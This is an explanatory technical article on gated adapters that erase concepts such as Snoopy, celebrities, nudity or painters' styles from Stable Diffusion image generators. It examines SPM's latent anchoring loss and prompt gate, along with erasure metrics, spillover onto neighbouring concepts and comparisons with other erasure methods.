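# Gated adapters for erasing concepts from image generators

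## What a gated erasure adapter is

Text-to-image models turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. They learn from very large collections of captioned images from the web, so they can also draw copyrighted characters, real celebrities, nudity or a living painter's style. Concept erasure means stopping a trained model from drawing one such thing, the target concept, while leaving its other abilities intact.

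Preserving other concepts has proved harder than erasing the target. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which three earlier methods that erased Snoopy also altered Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu, and even pictures of dogs and legislators. Mickey and SpongeBob are neighbour concepts, meaning that they resemble the target but should survive its erasure. Researchers therefore watch for both spillover, which is unwanted change to images of anything other than the target, and leakage, which is the target still appearing after erasure.

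An erasure adapter is a small module attached to a frozen model's layers to suppress one target, such as Snoopy. A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that is computed from each input and multiplied into the adapter's effect, so the adapter acts fully at 1 and has no effect at 0. The gate is meant to be near 1 when the input involves the target and near 0 otherwise. Most of the published evidence that this works comes from the people who built the methods, and much of it comes from tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an image model from 2022.

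### How a diffusion model draws from a prompt

Most of this research uses Stable Diffusion, an open model family. *What the DAAM* (2022) describes its three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors, roughly one per word. An autoencoder compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and can expand a latent back into an image. A large network between them, the U-Net, removes noise.

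To make a picture, the program starts with a latent of random noise and passes it to the U-Net with the encoded prompt. The U-Net estimates the noise in the latent, the program subtracts part of that estimate, and the cycle repeats, typically for a few dozen steps. The autoencoder then expands the cleaned latent into pixels. The U-Net learned to estimate noise from images with a known amount of noise added, using the error in its estimate as the training loss. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of denoising a compressed latent instead of pixels, to reduce the computation needed for training and sampling.

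Text enters the U-Net through cross-attention, and most of the adapters discussed here work on or near it. Each location in the half-finished image supplies a query vector Q. Each word of the encoded prompt supplies a key K and a value V. The layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the key vectors. In words, the layer compares each image location with every word of the prompt, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up the words' values in those proportions. A location whose query matches the key for "Snoopy" takes in a large share of Snoopy's value. Learned matrices produce Q, K and V, and those matrices are the usual place to attach an adapter.

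The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) puts Stable Diffusion's U-Net at about 860 million parameters and its text encoder at 123 million. The encoder is CLIP, a model trained to place matching texts and images close together in one space. Several prompt gates also use CLIP to measure similarity, as do several of the scores that researchers use to judge erasure, so a gate and its test can miss the same errors.

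Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer that handles text and image tokens with separate weights, as *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes. These models' layers are still matrix multiplications, so adapters attach to them in the same way.

### What the adapter adds and what the gate scales

A layer in such a network multiplies its input x by a large matrix W. The standard way to adapt it cheaply comes from work on language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix and added a second path beside it:

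h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original. A layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs has 409,600 weights, while a rank-one adapter for it has 1,280. Lyu and colleagues chose rank one for their "concept-semipermeable membrane", or SPM.

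Erasure adapters are usually trained to replace the target concept with a surrogate, which is whatever the model should draw instead. The surrogate might be an empty prompt, or "a celebrity" when the target is a named celebrity. Training pushes the adapted model's noise estimate for the target concept towards the frozen model's estimate for the surrogate.

A gated adapter multiplies the added path by one more number:

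output = Wx + g · A(x)

A(x) now stands for the adapter's output, whether that is a low-rank product or a nonlinear function. Methods differ mostly in what determines g.

The program computes a prompt gate once, from the text or its encoding, and applies the same value throughout the generation. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the encodings of prompts that contain the target and measures how far a new prompt lies from them. This distance, r, equals 1 at the edge of the target region. The gate is a smooth step, σ((1 − r)/0.2), where σ is the logistic function. Its value is about 0.993 at the centre of the region, 0.5 at the edge and about 0.007 at twice the edge distance.

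A feature gate is calculated from image features, the network's internal values as it generates the picture, so the gate's value can change between layers and between steps. *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Lim and Chun, 2025) presents GLoCE, which computes a separate gate for every image token.

**The layer and the denoising step.** Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, use

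output = input + η(t) · γ · A(input)

where γ is a feature gate that each layer computes for itself and η(t) depends only on the step. Here γ reflects how much of the layer's average feature lies along directions that the authors had linked to the target. When that share exceeds a threshold by 0.1 the gate is about 0.98, and when it falls short by 0.1 the gate is about 0.02. The time factor stays near zero through the early, noisiest steps and switches to nearly one at a point that the authors set for each concept. An adapter can thus stay idle while the layout forms.

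*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) builds a 32-by-32 map of gate values across the image and enlarges it to fit each layer. The method resembles a gated adapter, but its gate deletes features in the marked region by setting them to zero.

A prompt gate takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but the prompt doesn't always predict the image well. *DSS* (2026) compares text encodings with features from the middle of the network on awkward prompts. It finds that text encodings react strongly to sensitive-looking words even when the resulting image is harmless, while the network features track the image more closely. The examples are qualitative, so they support the direction of the difference better than its size.

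### How it differs from a weight edit, a prompt filter and an image checker

Many erasure methods change the model's weights directly. An ungated adapter can do the same, because its owner can add BA into W once and discard the separate module. Hu and colleagues list this as an advantage, since the merged model runs as fast as the original. The merged change then acts on every input. A gated adapter can't be permanently merged, because g varies by prompt or by feature, so it adds computation to each generation. Lyu and colleagues report that theirs adds 0.15 seconds per erased concept to about 3 seconds per image.

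Prompt filters work on the text before the image model runs. They range from lists of banned words to language models that classify and rewrite requests, as in OpenAI's DALL·E 3. A prompt gate processes the same text but outputs a setting for the image model instead of a refusal, so the user still gets a picture, but without the target in it. Like a filter, it can miss a prompt that calls for the target without naming it.

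Image checkers inspect the finished picture and withhold it if a classifier flags it. By then the model has already done the computation, and the checker cannot repair the image. Lee and colleagues add that anyone can switch such safeguards off, which matters for models that people run on their own machines.

In *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong and colleagues list "module disabling" among the ways to get around methods that act only at generation time. The same objection applies to gated adapters, though the papers that propose them discuss it less. A pluggable adapter leaves the original weights intact, so anyone who has the files can leave the adapter out. Gating therefore suits a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights. Lyu and colleagues propose combining their adapter with filters and checkers.

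### The argument for gating, and two ways for a gate to go wrong

The case for a gate is a short argument:

- On inputs unrelated to the target, the gate is near zero.
- An adapter scaled to zero changes nothing.
- Therefore the model's images for unrelated prompts stay as they were.

An adapter scaled to zero changes nothing, since Wx + 0 · A(x) = Wx. But a logistic gate never quite reaches zero, so the adapter adds a small residue at many layers on every denoising step, and a model with twenty adapters collects twenty such residues. A nearly closed gate therefore leaves the model only approximately unchanged, and the size of the change has to be measured.

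The claim that the gate stays closed on unrelated inputs is empirical and can be false. A false opening, in which the gate lets the adapter act on an input that does not call for the target, causes spillover.

A missed opening is the reverse error, in which the gate stays shut or nearly shut on an input that does call for the target. It breaks neither premise, and unrelated prompts are as safe as before. But erasure also depends on an assumption that the argument leaves out, that the gate opens whenever it should. When the gate wrongly scales the adapter to zero, the adapter changes nothing and the model draws the target as if nobody had erased it.

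| | Gate open | Gate shut |
|---|---|---|
| **Input calls for the target** | Adapter suppresses the target, as intended | Missed opening: the target appears (leakage) |
| **Input does not call for the target** | False opening: the image changes needlessly (spillover) | Original image, as intended |

A prompt gate makes its two kinds of error when the text and the picture disagree. The test set in *DSS* deliberately includes such cases: alarming text with a harmless image, and innocent text with a harmful one. Raising a gate's threshold makes false openings rarer and missed openings more common. In GRACE, Gong and colleagues add a margin of 0.03 to the threshold they derive for unrelated features. This is enough to ignore chance resemblance without, in their view, making the gate too hard to open.

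A prompt that asks for a target celebrity standing beside someone else does not fit the table. The gate should open for this prompt, but if g is a single number for the whole image, the adapter then acts on both faces and causes spillover. Lee and colleagues built their token-by-token gate for this case.

### How researchers score erasure

**CLIP score** measures how well an image matches a text by the similarity of their CLIP encodings. Erasure should lower the score for the target concept and leave other scores steady. Papers scale the score differently, so comparisons are safe only within one paper. Unedited Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores about 74 on Snoopy prompts in Lyu and colleagues' tables and about 31 on everyday captions in Lee and colleagues'.

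**CLIP error rate** is the share of images made from target prompts that CLIP classifies as closer to the surrogate than to the target. A higher rate means more thorough erasure. Lyu and colleagues' adapter raised the rate for Snoopy from 0.62% to 20.12%, so CLIP still classified about four in five images as closer to Snoopy. They consider the erasure sufficient based on sample images. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on CLIP error rate alone.

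**FID**, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector, and the formula takes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Identical sets of images have an FID of zero. FID against the original model's images for the same prompts measures how much the erasure changed the output, and lower is better. FID against real photographs measures general image quality, and the original model has a score too. **KID**, the Kernel Inception Distance, makes the same kind of comparison without assuming that the vectors follow a bell curve, and is more dependable on small sets. Lee and colleagues use it for non-target celebrities, styles and characters.

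**Classifier accuracy** is measured by running a specialised detector on the images. For celebrities, Lee and colleagues use GIPHY's detector. Accuracy should fall towards zero on target concepts and stay at the original model's level on the remaining concepts. In their test on 100 other celebrities, that level was about 91%.

The **harmonic mean** folds the two accuracies into one figure:

H = 2 / (1/(1 − target accuracy) + 1/(remaining accuracy))

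The harmonic mean is low when either success rate is low. One version of ESD, a 2023 method that fine-tunes the model's weights, erased Anne Hathaway completely, for a target accuracy of 0%. But the detector recognised the second celebrity who should have appeared in the same images only 4.67% of the time. The harmonic mean of the two success rates is 2 / (1/1 + 1/0.0467), or 8.92%, while their ordinary average is 52%.

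**Attack success rate** is the share of generated images in which the unwanted content still appears, so lower is better. Lee and colleagues reserve the term for prompts that an adversary has designed to bring back an erased concept. In *Gaussian Core LoRA*, Gong and colleagues also apply it to a standard set of risky prompts with no attacker involved, on which unedited Stable Diffusion v1.5 scores 55% in the sexual category. A rate measured on one kind of prompt is weak evidence about the rate on the other.

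Many papers measure general preservation by FID on COCO-30K, which compares images generated from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs with real photographs. This score can stay good even when erasure severely damages neighbouring concepts. When Lyu and colleagues erased Snoopy with ESD, it rose only from 13.24 to 13.68. But the FID between the edited model's images of Mickey and the original model's was 129, compared with 28 for their own adapter. When Lee and colleagues erased fifty celebrities with a variant of ESD, the COCO-30K FID rose only from 14.04 to 14.40, while recognition of other celebrities fell from 91% to 10%.

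Part of the reason is that FID compares whole collections and not individual pictures, so a model that draws a different but equally plausible kitchen for every kitchen caption scores just as well. Some edited models in Lee and colleagues' comparison even scored better than the untouched original. The larger reason is that the damage falls mostly on concepts close to the target, and captions about dogs, trucks and kitchens rarely involve concepts close to a cartoon beagle or a film star. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) erased ten concepts with the same algorithm and settings, varying only the surrogate. Concepts close to the target suffered substantially more than randomly chosen unrelated ones, and the harm was worst when the surrogate was far from the target.

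## One-dimensional adapters and the latent anchoring loss

Lyu and colleagues designed SPM in 2023 to limit this kind of damage to nearby concepts. It protects them with a training loss called latent anchoring and a prompt gate. They report scores for SPM on Stable Diffusion v1.4, but published only sample images for the newer Stable Diffusion v2.1 and SDXL.

### The regulator and the erasing signal

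For a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, SPM changes the output to

y = Wx + (v_reg · x) v_sig

The regulator, v_reg, is a vector as long as the input, and the erasing signal, v_sig, is a vector as long as the output. The layer takes the dot product of the regulator and the input, scales the erasing signal by the result, and adds it to the normal output. In LoRA's notation, v_sig is B and v_reg is the single row of A.

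The erasing signal fixes the direction in which a layer's output can move, and the regulator sets how far it moves for a given input. Lyu and colleagues attach these pairs to the U-Net's linear and convolutional layers, which adds about 0.05% to the model's parameters. The erasing signals start training at zero, as the output-side weights do in LoRA.

SPM has a kind of switch even without a separate gate, because the product v_reg · x depends on the input. With a regulator of (2, 0), an input of (1, 0) gives 2, an input of (0.5, 0.87) gives 1, and an input of (0, 1) gives 0. Training can rotate the regulator until it lines up with inputs that involve Snoopy and is roughly perpendicular to others. In the cross-attention layers that produce keys and values, x encodes a word of the prompt, so the adapter can respond to some words more than others. In other layers, x is an image feature, and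 the response varies across the image and between denoising steps.

The switch is weak because it is linear. An input that overlaps half as much with the regulator still receives half as much of the erasing signal, whereas a logistic gate with a well-placed threshold would reduce the signal to almost nothing. In the example above, an input of (−1, 0) gives −2, which pushes the output in the opposite direction to the erasing signal and also changes the image. Only inputs at right angles to the regulator are unaffected. If Snoopy and Mickey share features that mark them as cartoon characters, a regulator that responds to those features will respond to both.

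### The erasing loss

The part of the training loss that removes the target is

L_era = E ‖ ε′(c_tar) − ε(c_sur) + η [ε(c_tar) − ε(c_sur)] ‖²

Here ε is the frozen model's noise estimate and ε′ is the estimate with the adapter in place. The encodings of the target and the surrogate are c_tar and c_sur, and E is an average over noisy latents and denoising steps. Only the first term can change during training. The loss reaches zero when

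ε′(c_tar) = ε(c_sur) − η [ε(c_tar) − ε(c_sur)]

The term ε(c_sur) is the frozen model's estimate for the surrogate prompt. The bracket is how much the target changes the estimate. Subtracting it moves the goal beyond the surrogate, away from the target, and η sets how far. Suppose that for one entry of the latent, the frozen model estimates 0.5 for Snoopy and 0.2 for the empty prompt, which is the surrogate here. The adapted model's goal for Snoopy is then 0.2 if η is 0, −0.1 if η is 1, and −0.7 if η is 3.

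This arithmetic works on concepts because a noise estimate is, up to a scale factor, the gradient of the logarithm of an image's probability given the prompt. Adding and subtracting noise estimates therefore corresponds to multiplying and dividing probabilities. The goal above steers the model towards images in proportion to

p(image | surrogate) × [p(image | surrogate) / p(image | target)]^η

At η = 1, the goal favors images that are likely under the surrogate and unlikely under the target. The frozen model supplies every quantity in this goal, so Lyu and colleagues need no real or synthetic training images.

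They use the empty prompt as the surrogate in all their main experiments because picking a named stand-in for each target can be hard and ambiguous, especially when the target isn't a specific character or object. They also train adapters that turn Wonder Woman into the actress Gal Gadot, Luke Skywalker into Darth Vader, and the Joker into Batman, and show sample images from these.

Later work suggests that using the empty prompt as a surrogate harms other concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) compares seven surrogates for each erased concept, including a synonym, related concepts, unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. In all five groups of concepts it covers, a closely related surrogate preserved other concepts best. The empty prompt did about as badly as an unrelated concept, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding in *SELECT* that distant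 surrogates do more harm. Lyu and colleagues give no preservation scores for their named surrogates, so it is unclear how much of this harm anchoring prevents.

### How latent anchoring chooses what to protect

The erasing loss contains only the target and the surrogate, so it does not penalise changes to images of other concepts, such as Mickey or a legislator. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports one result of this, that erasing "nudity" towards a neutral surrogate lowers the quality of images of "woman" and "person".

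Ideally, training would also minimise

E ‖ ε′(c) − ε(c) ‖²

over every encoding c that the text encoder can produce. The adapted model would then give the same estimate as the original for everything. Lyu and colleagues raise two objections to their own ideal. The space of encodings is continuous and far too large to cover. The objective also partly contradicts the erasing loss, since the space includes the target itself, where the erasing loss requires a different estimate and this objective requires the same one. Encodings of synonyms and longer descriptions of the target raise the same conflict.

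Latent anchoring replaces the full space with a sample. It draws encodings with probability

P(c) ∝ (1 − |cos(c, c_tar)|)^α

where the cosine measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for right angles. The anchoring loss L_anc is the squared difference ‖ε′(c) − ε(c)‖² averaged over the sampled encodings, which serve as anchors. The total loss is

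L = L_era + λ L_anc

Lyu and colleagues set α and η to 1 and λ to 1,000 by default. They train for 3,000 steps with four anchors per step, or about 12,000 anchors in all.

At α = 1, encodings with cosines of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so the most distant is nine times as likely to become an anchor as the closest. At α = 2, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, and the most distant is 81 times as likely. The target itself has a cosine of 1, so its weight is zero.

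These weights apply to single encodings, so how often anchors come from a given distance also depends on the number of encodings there. For example, if a space had 10 encodings at cosine 0.9, 100 at 0.5 and 1,000 at 0.1, the groups would have total weights of 1, 50 and 900 at α = 1. About one anchor in 950 would then come from the closest group, or about 13 in a training run with 12,000 anchors.

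### The closest neighbours get the least protection

The concepts that erasure is most likely to damage thus get the fewest anchors. Lyu and colleagues intend this for synonyms, because if training kept the model's output for "Mickey Mouse" unchanged, a user could bring back an erased "Mickey" by typing the longer name. In their sample images, erasing "Mickey" also removes "Mickey Mouse" but largely preserves "mouse", and erasing "Batman" largely preserves other concepts whose names end in "man".

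However, a synonym and a separate character can have the same cosine similarity to the target. For example, erasing Mickey Mouse also alters Minnie Mouse. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, accordingly describe SPM's loss as an anchoring loss for distant concepts.

The scores from erasing Snoopy fit this description. These FIDs are measured against the original model's images, and SPM's scores include the effect of its prompt gate.

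| Images of | FID with ESD | FID with SPM | ESD's FID divided by SPM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mickey | 129.07 | 28.39 | 4.5 |
| SpongeBob | 113.90 | 30.75 | 3.7 |
| Pikachu | 72.18 | 18.61 | 3.9 |
| Dog | 45.94 | 10.11 | 4.5 |
| Legislator | 55.18 | 7.40 | 7.5 |

With SPM, the three cartoon characters have FIDs roughly two to four times those of the dog and the legislator. The sampling rule can't be the only cause, since ESD has no anchoring loss and also damages the characters more than the other two concepts. SPM's advantage over ESD is largest for the legislator, as expected from the rule, but it is no smaller for Mickey than for the dog.

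Erasing single paintings produced a similar ordering. Lyu and colleagues removed Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and compared images from the edited and original models using SSCD, a copy-detection score that rises with similarity. The *Great Wave* scored 0.04, two other Hokusai prints scored 0.77 and 0.75, and paintings by Vermeer and Monet scored 0.99 and 0.91. They see no perceptible change in the related works.

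An independent test, *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025), was much less favourable to SPM. It erased everyday objects with six methods, including SPM, each at its default settings. The 5,056 prompts combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials, as in "small red wooden car". The researchers generated four images per prompt and used several recognition models to check whether the requested object appeared. For concepts that should have survived, CLIP recognised the object in 92% of the original model's images and 53% of SPM's. SPM's figure was the lowest of the six, although ESD's 54% is too close to separate the two. The erased object also remained visible most often with SPM, in 34% of images. Across the methods, concepts closer to the erased one survived less well.

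The fall of almost 40 points, averaged over all the concepts that should have survived, is hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' results, in which CLIP recognised SpongeBob almost as reliably after SPM had erased Snoopy as before. "Car" is a much broader target than Snoopy, and "red bus" is very close to "red car", but neither difference obviously accounts for so large a fall. Until someone explains the gap, the published scores are better evidence about erasing cartoon characters than about erasing ordinary objects.

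Closeness to the target doesn't explain all the damage. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* found that erasure's effects were mostly sparse and local, but that "bell cote" and "oboe" were damaged whichever concept was the target.

Another way to protect close neighbours is to list them explicitly. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) presents CARE, which records the cross-attention values of a small bank of concepts to keep. It computes their covariance matrix Σ, with a small constant added along the diagonal, and replaces the target's direction t with Σ⁻¹t. This shrinks the parts of t along which the retained concepts have large values. For example, if t is (1, 1) and Σ has 10 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the new direction is (0.1, 10), so erasure acts almost entirely along the second axis. The bank can include the target's nearest neighbours,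 which SPM's rule rarely samples, but someone has to identify them in advance.

Work on anchors also still uses old models. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), which retrains the layers that produce keys and values, runs its main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Anchoring compared with replaying images

Earlier methods protected other concepts by replay. Concept Ablation and Selective Amnesia, both from 2023, generate images from a set of prompts and train the edited model on those images while erasing the target concept. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, each surrogate concept has 1,000 images generated from 200 ChatGPT-written prompts. Selective Amnesia adds images from 5,000 random prompts.

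Latent anchoring samples points in the space of encodings, including points that match no phrase. Lyu and colleagues argue that a few thousand prompts cover very little of what the model can draw and carry their writers' biases. However, anchors that match no phrase may protect parts of the space that users never reach. The method needs no training images, because the frozen model's noise estimate is the training target at each anchor.

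The replay methods changed other images more than SPM did. After the methods erased Snoopy, the FID on everyday captions rose from the original model's 13.24 to 15.42 for Concept Ablation and 16.84 for Selective Amnesia, but stayed at 13.24 for SPM. On pictures of dogs, the FID was 96.36 for Concept Ablation, 75.72 for Selective Amnesia and 10.11 for SPM, even though both replay methods used "dog" as the surrogate. The CLIP scores for "dog" barely changed, so the models still drew dogs, but different ones from the original model's.

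Lyu and colleagues also compare computing time, in hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, for c concepts and n models. The total assumes 20 concepts, five models and 60 prompts per model.

| Method | Preparing data (hours) | Training (hours) | Each image (seconds) | Total (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 0.7cn | 3 | 70.25 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.15cn | 0.25cn | 3 | 40.25 |
| Selective Amnesia | 20n + 4cn | 36cn | 3 | 4,100.25 |
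| SPM | 0 | 1.2c | 3 + 0.15c | 24.5 |

SPM takes far less time than Selective Amnesia in any setting. Erasing one concept from one model takes 1.2 hours with SPM and 60 with Selective Amnesia. But ESD takes 0.7 hours for the same job and Concept Ablation takes 0.4. SPM's total over several models is lower than theirs because its training time does not depend on n, the number of models. Lyu and colleagues train each adapter once and attach it unchanged to other models derived from Stable Diffusion. This saves time over Concept Ablation only with more than three models.

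The total also assumes only 300 images, from 60 prompts on each of five models. With 20 adapters attached, each image takes 6 seconds instead of 3. SPM saves 16 hours of preparation and training over Concept Ablation in this example, but the slower generation cancels that saving after about 19,200 images, which a busy service would generate quickly.

### Adapter size and erasing strength

Lyu and colleagues tested whether one regulator and one erasing signal per layer are enough to capture a concept by erasing Mickey with adapters of 1, 2, 4 and 8 dimensions. Each extra dimension adds another regulator and signal to every layer. The CLIP error rate for Mickey was 13.50%, 15.25%, 14.88% and 16.62%, respectively, against 2.50% for the original model. The FID for Snoopy stayed between 31.21 and 32.08, and the scores for the other concepts showed no trend either. The eight-dimensional adapter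 erased slightly more than the one-dimensional one by CLIP error rate, but all the images came from one fixed random seed, and a three-point gap is hard to interpret without repeat runs.

The size of the adapter does not seem to limit erasure here. A one-dimensional adapter erased Mickey far more thoroughly when Lyu and colleagues removed both latent anchoring and the prompt gate, but this badly damaged other concepts. The test covers only one cartoon character. To erase nudity, they instead trained for 15,000 steps, raised η to 3, cut λ to 100 and doubled the adapter's strength at generation time.

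They tested η by erasing Snoopy, for which the original model has a CLIP score of 74.43 and a CLIP error rate of 0.62%.

| η | CLIP score, Snoopy | CLIP error rate, Snoopy | FID, Mickey | FID, SpongeBob | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.49 | 18.13% | 27.06 | 30.44 | 9.76 | 6.50 |
| 1 | 55.48 | 20.12% | 28.39 | 30.75 | 10.11 | 7.40 |
| 3 | 52.86 | 31.75% | 28.90 | 32.41 | 11.65 | 8.66 |
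| 10 | 50.59 | 41.38% | 29.80 | 33.75 | 12.57 | 10.08 |

Raising η from 0.5 to 10 more than doubled the error rate, while the FID on everyday captions rose only from 13.24 to 13.26. Spillover grew for every concept in the table. The FID rose by 10% for Mickey and 55% for the legislator, though the legislator's images still changed least.

On these numbers, η = 10 looks better than the default of 1, which Lyu and colleagues adopted without a careful search. But the two CLIP measures only reflect how much a picture resembles Snoopy. A stronger push away from the target could also disturb the background or the other objects in a prompt that mentions Snoopy, and neither measure would detect this.

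## Gates that read the prompt

Latent anchoring limits spillover while an adapter trains. SPM also limits it at generation time with a prompt gate, which Lyu and colleagues call Facilitated Transport. They added the gate because several adapters in one model still interfered with each other after anchoring.

A layer in a model with several adapters computes

y = Wx + Σ γ_c(p) (v_reg,c · x) v_sig,c

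The sum runs over the erased concepts c, and γ_c(p) is the gate for concept c given the prompt p. The gate multiplies the regulator's response to the input x.

### Two similarity scores and a maximum

The gate starts from a sentence score, s_f, which is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the target's name and of the whole prompt. Lyu and colleagues call s_f a cosine distance, but they must mean similarity, because the gate has to rise with s_f.

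The sentence score is unreliable for long prompts. In one example, the target is "Van Gogh" and the prompt describes a swirling night sky above a village and ends "in the style of Van Gogh". The sentence score is only 0.46 because most of the prompt is about the sky and the village. A gate based on this score alone would run the adapter at less than half strength.

They therefore add a token score:

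s_t = |T(c) ∩ T(p)| / |T(c)|

T splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The score is the share of the concept's tokens that also occur in the prompt. The denominator counts only the concept's tokens, so a longer prompt cannot dilute the score. The gate is the larger of the two scores:

γ_c(p) = max(s_f, s_t)

If the tokenizer splits "Van Gogh" into "van" and "gogh", the example prompt contains both tokens. The token score is 2/2 = 1, and the gate is max(0.46, 1) = 1. If the prompt ended "in the style of Picasso" instead, the token score would be 0/2 = 0 and the gate would equal the sentence score.

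Taking the maximum favours erasure because either score can open the gate by itself. The gate wrongly stays closed only if both scores are too low, as can happen with a paraphrase that never names the target. But one score that is too high is enough to open it wrongly. For example, a prompt about a delivery van matches one of the two tokens in "Van Gogh" and gets a gate of at least 0.5.

The gate needs no training and depends only on text, so the same rule applies when someone moves an adapter to another image model. But it measures only how relevant the prompt is to the erased concept, and two models can respond very differently to the same prompt. Lyu and colleagues report that their nudity adapter failed to clothe the figures when they moved it to community-made models and kept the gate at 1. It worked only after they raised the strength to 2 by hand.

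### A continuous scale with no threshold

The gate is exactly zero only if the prompt shares no token with the target's name and the cosine is zero or negative. Otherwise the adapter runs at some fraction of its strength. A prompt with a sentence score of 0.2 and no shared tokens would get a fifth of the full effect. Lyu and colleagues write that "the transport is deactivated when the relevance is low", which suggests that the adapter acts only on target concepts, but under their formula it can also act on others.

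Their scores show that the gate does not always reach zero for unrelated concepts. They generate all images from one fixed seed, so a gate of zero would leave a concept's images identical to the original model's. But images of a legislator, which they picked at random as an unrelated concept, changed slightly when they erased Snoopy or Mickey.

A threshold would remove most of this residue. For example, a logistic gate could replace γ with σ((γ − 0.5)/0.05), which would reduce a score of 0.2 to about 0.002 and leave a score of 1 almost unchanged. But it would also reduce a score of 0.4 to 0.12, and the Van Gogh example shows that a prompt meant to produce the target can have a sentence score in that range. SPM's continuous scale partly suppresses the target in such cases, but it also slightly alters many unrelated images.

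Raising the adapter's strength also raises the residue. For artistic styles, Lyu and colleagues recommend doubling γ, which turns a gate of 1 into 2 and a gate of 0.2 into 0.4. They say this does not compromise other concepts. In their style tests, erasing Van Gogh with SPM produced FIDs of 35 for Picasso, 56 for Rembrandt, 61 for Andy Warhol and 62 for Caravaggio. ESD's FIDs for the same artists were between 91 and 124, so SPM changed the other styles much less, but it still changed them. These scores are not comparable with the scores for characters because they come from 400 images per artist, and FID tends to be higher on small sets.

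### The ablation on Mickey

To separate the effects of anchoring and the gate, Lyu and colleagues erased Mickey from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both.

| Safeguards | CLIP score, Mickey | CLIP error rate, Mickey | FID, Snoopy | FID, SpongeBob | FID, dog | FID, legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 71.94 | 2.50% | – | – | – | – |
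| Neither | 45.68 | 78.88% | 103.50 | 120.97 | 37.80 | 60.61 |
| Anchoring only | 53.67 | 35.12% | 50.33 | 57.35 | 16.52 | 27.29 |
| Gate only | 54.06 | 41.12% | 42.25 | 44.54 | 17.69 | 28.34 |
| Both | 63.04 | 13.50% | 31.28 | 36.02 | 7.40 | 10.67 |

Without safeguards, the adapter badly damaged everything, including the legislator. Each safeguard alone cut the FIDs by half or more. The gate alone protected Snoopy and SpongeBob better than anchoring alone, and protected the dog and the legislator about equally well, although it adds nothing to the training.

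Anchoring and the gate combine better for concepts far from the target than for close ones. For the legislator, anchoring alone reduced FID to 45% of its unprotected value and the gate alone reduced it to 47%. If the two reductions multiplied, both together would leave 21%, and the measured figure is 18%. For SpongeBob, anchoring left 47% and the gate left 37%, which would multiply to 17%, but both together left 30%. This is only a rough check, because FID does not rise in proportion to the change in a picture. The pattern does fit the design, since both safeguards rely on similarity to the target in CLIP's text space. Both are weakest near the target, where anchoring samples the fewest anchors and the gate opens widest.

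In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) reran SPM on Stable Diffusion v1.4 as a baseline for their method, which edits the model's weights directly. They tested SPM with the gate on and with the strength fixed at 1. Their CLIP scores use a different scale, on which the unedited model scores 28.51 for Snoopy.

| Concepts erased | Gate | CLIP score, Snoopy | FID, Pikachu | FID, Hello Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
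| Snoopy | On | 23.72 | 19.82 | 30.95 |
| Snoopy | Off | 23.72 | 25.95 | 42.53 |
| Snoopy and Mickey | On | 23.18 | 27.13 | 39.61 |
| Snoopy and Mickey | Off | 22.45 | 42.63 | 68.75 |

The rerun confirms that the gate reduces spillover. With one concept erased, it cut the FIDs for Pikachu and Hello Kitty by about a quarter, compared with 37% to 40% for Mickey's neighbours when Lyu and colleagues added the gate to anchoring.

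### What the target scores mean

In the Mickey ablation, every safeguard that protected other concepts also made the erasure look weaker. The full method lowered Mickey's CLIP score by 8.90 points, compared with 26.26 for the unprotected adapter. CLIP still classified 86.5% of the images as closer to Mickey than to the surrogate.

Lyu and colleagues say that Mickey is erased with or without the safeguards, and the main figure in their sample images no longer looks like him in either case. They attribute the differences in score to other parts of the picture, such as the background, and argue that lowering the score further brings diminishing returns and harms other concepts.

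This is plausible, because CLIP encodes the whole picture, not only the main figure. *Unmasking the Veil* (2024), a study of a different erasure method, warns that a fall in CLIP score cannot be attributed to erasure alone, since the score compares the image with the entire prompt. SPM's scores compare the image with only the concept's name, but changes elsewhere in the image can still affect them. The adapter also altered more than its target in one of the failure cases that Lyu and colleagues publish. The prompt named Mickey, and the adapter changed the picture even though the original model had not drawn him.

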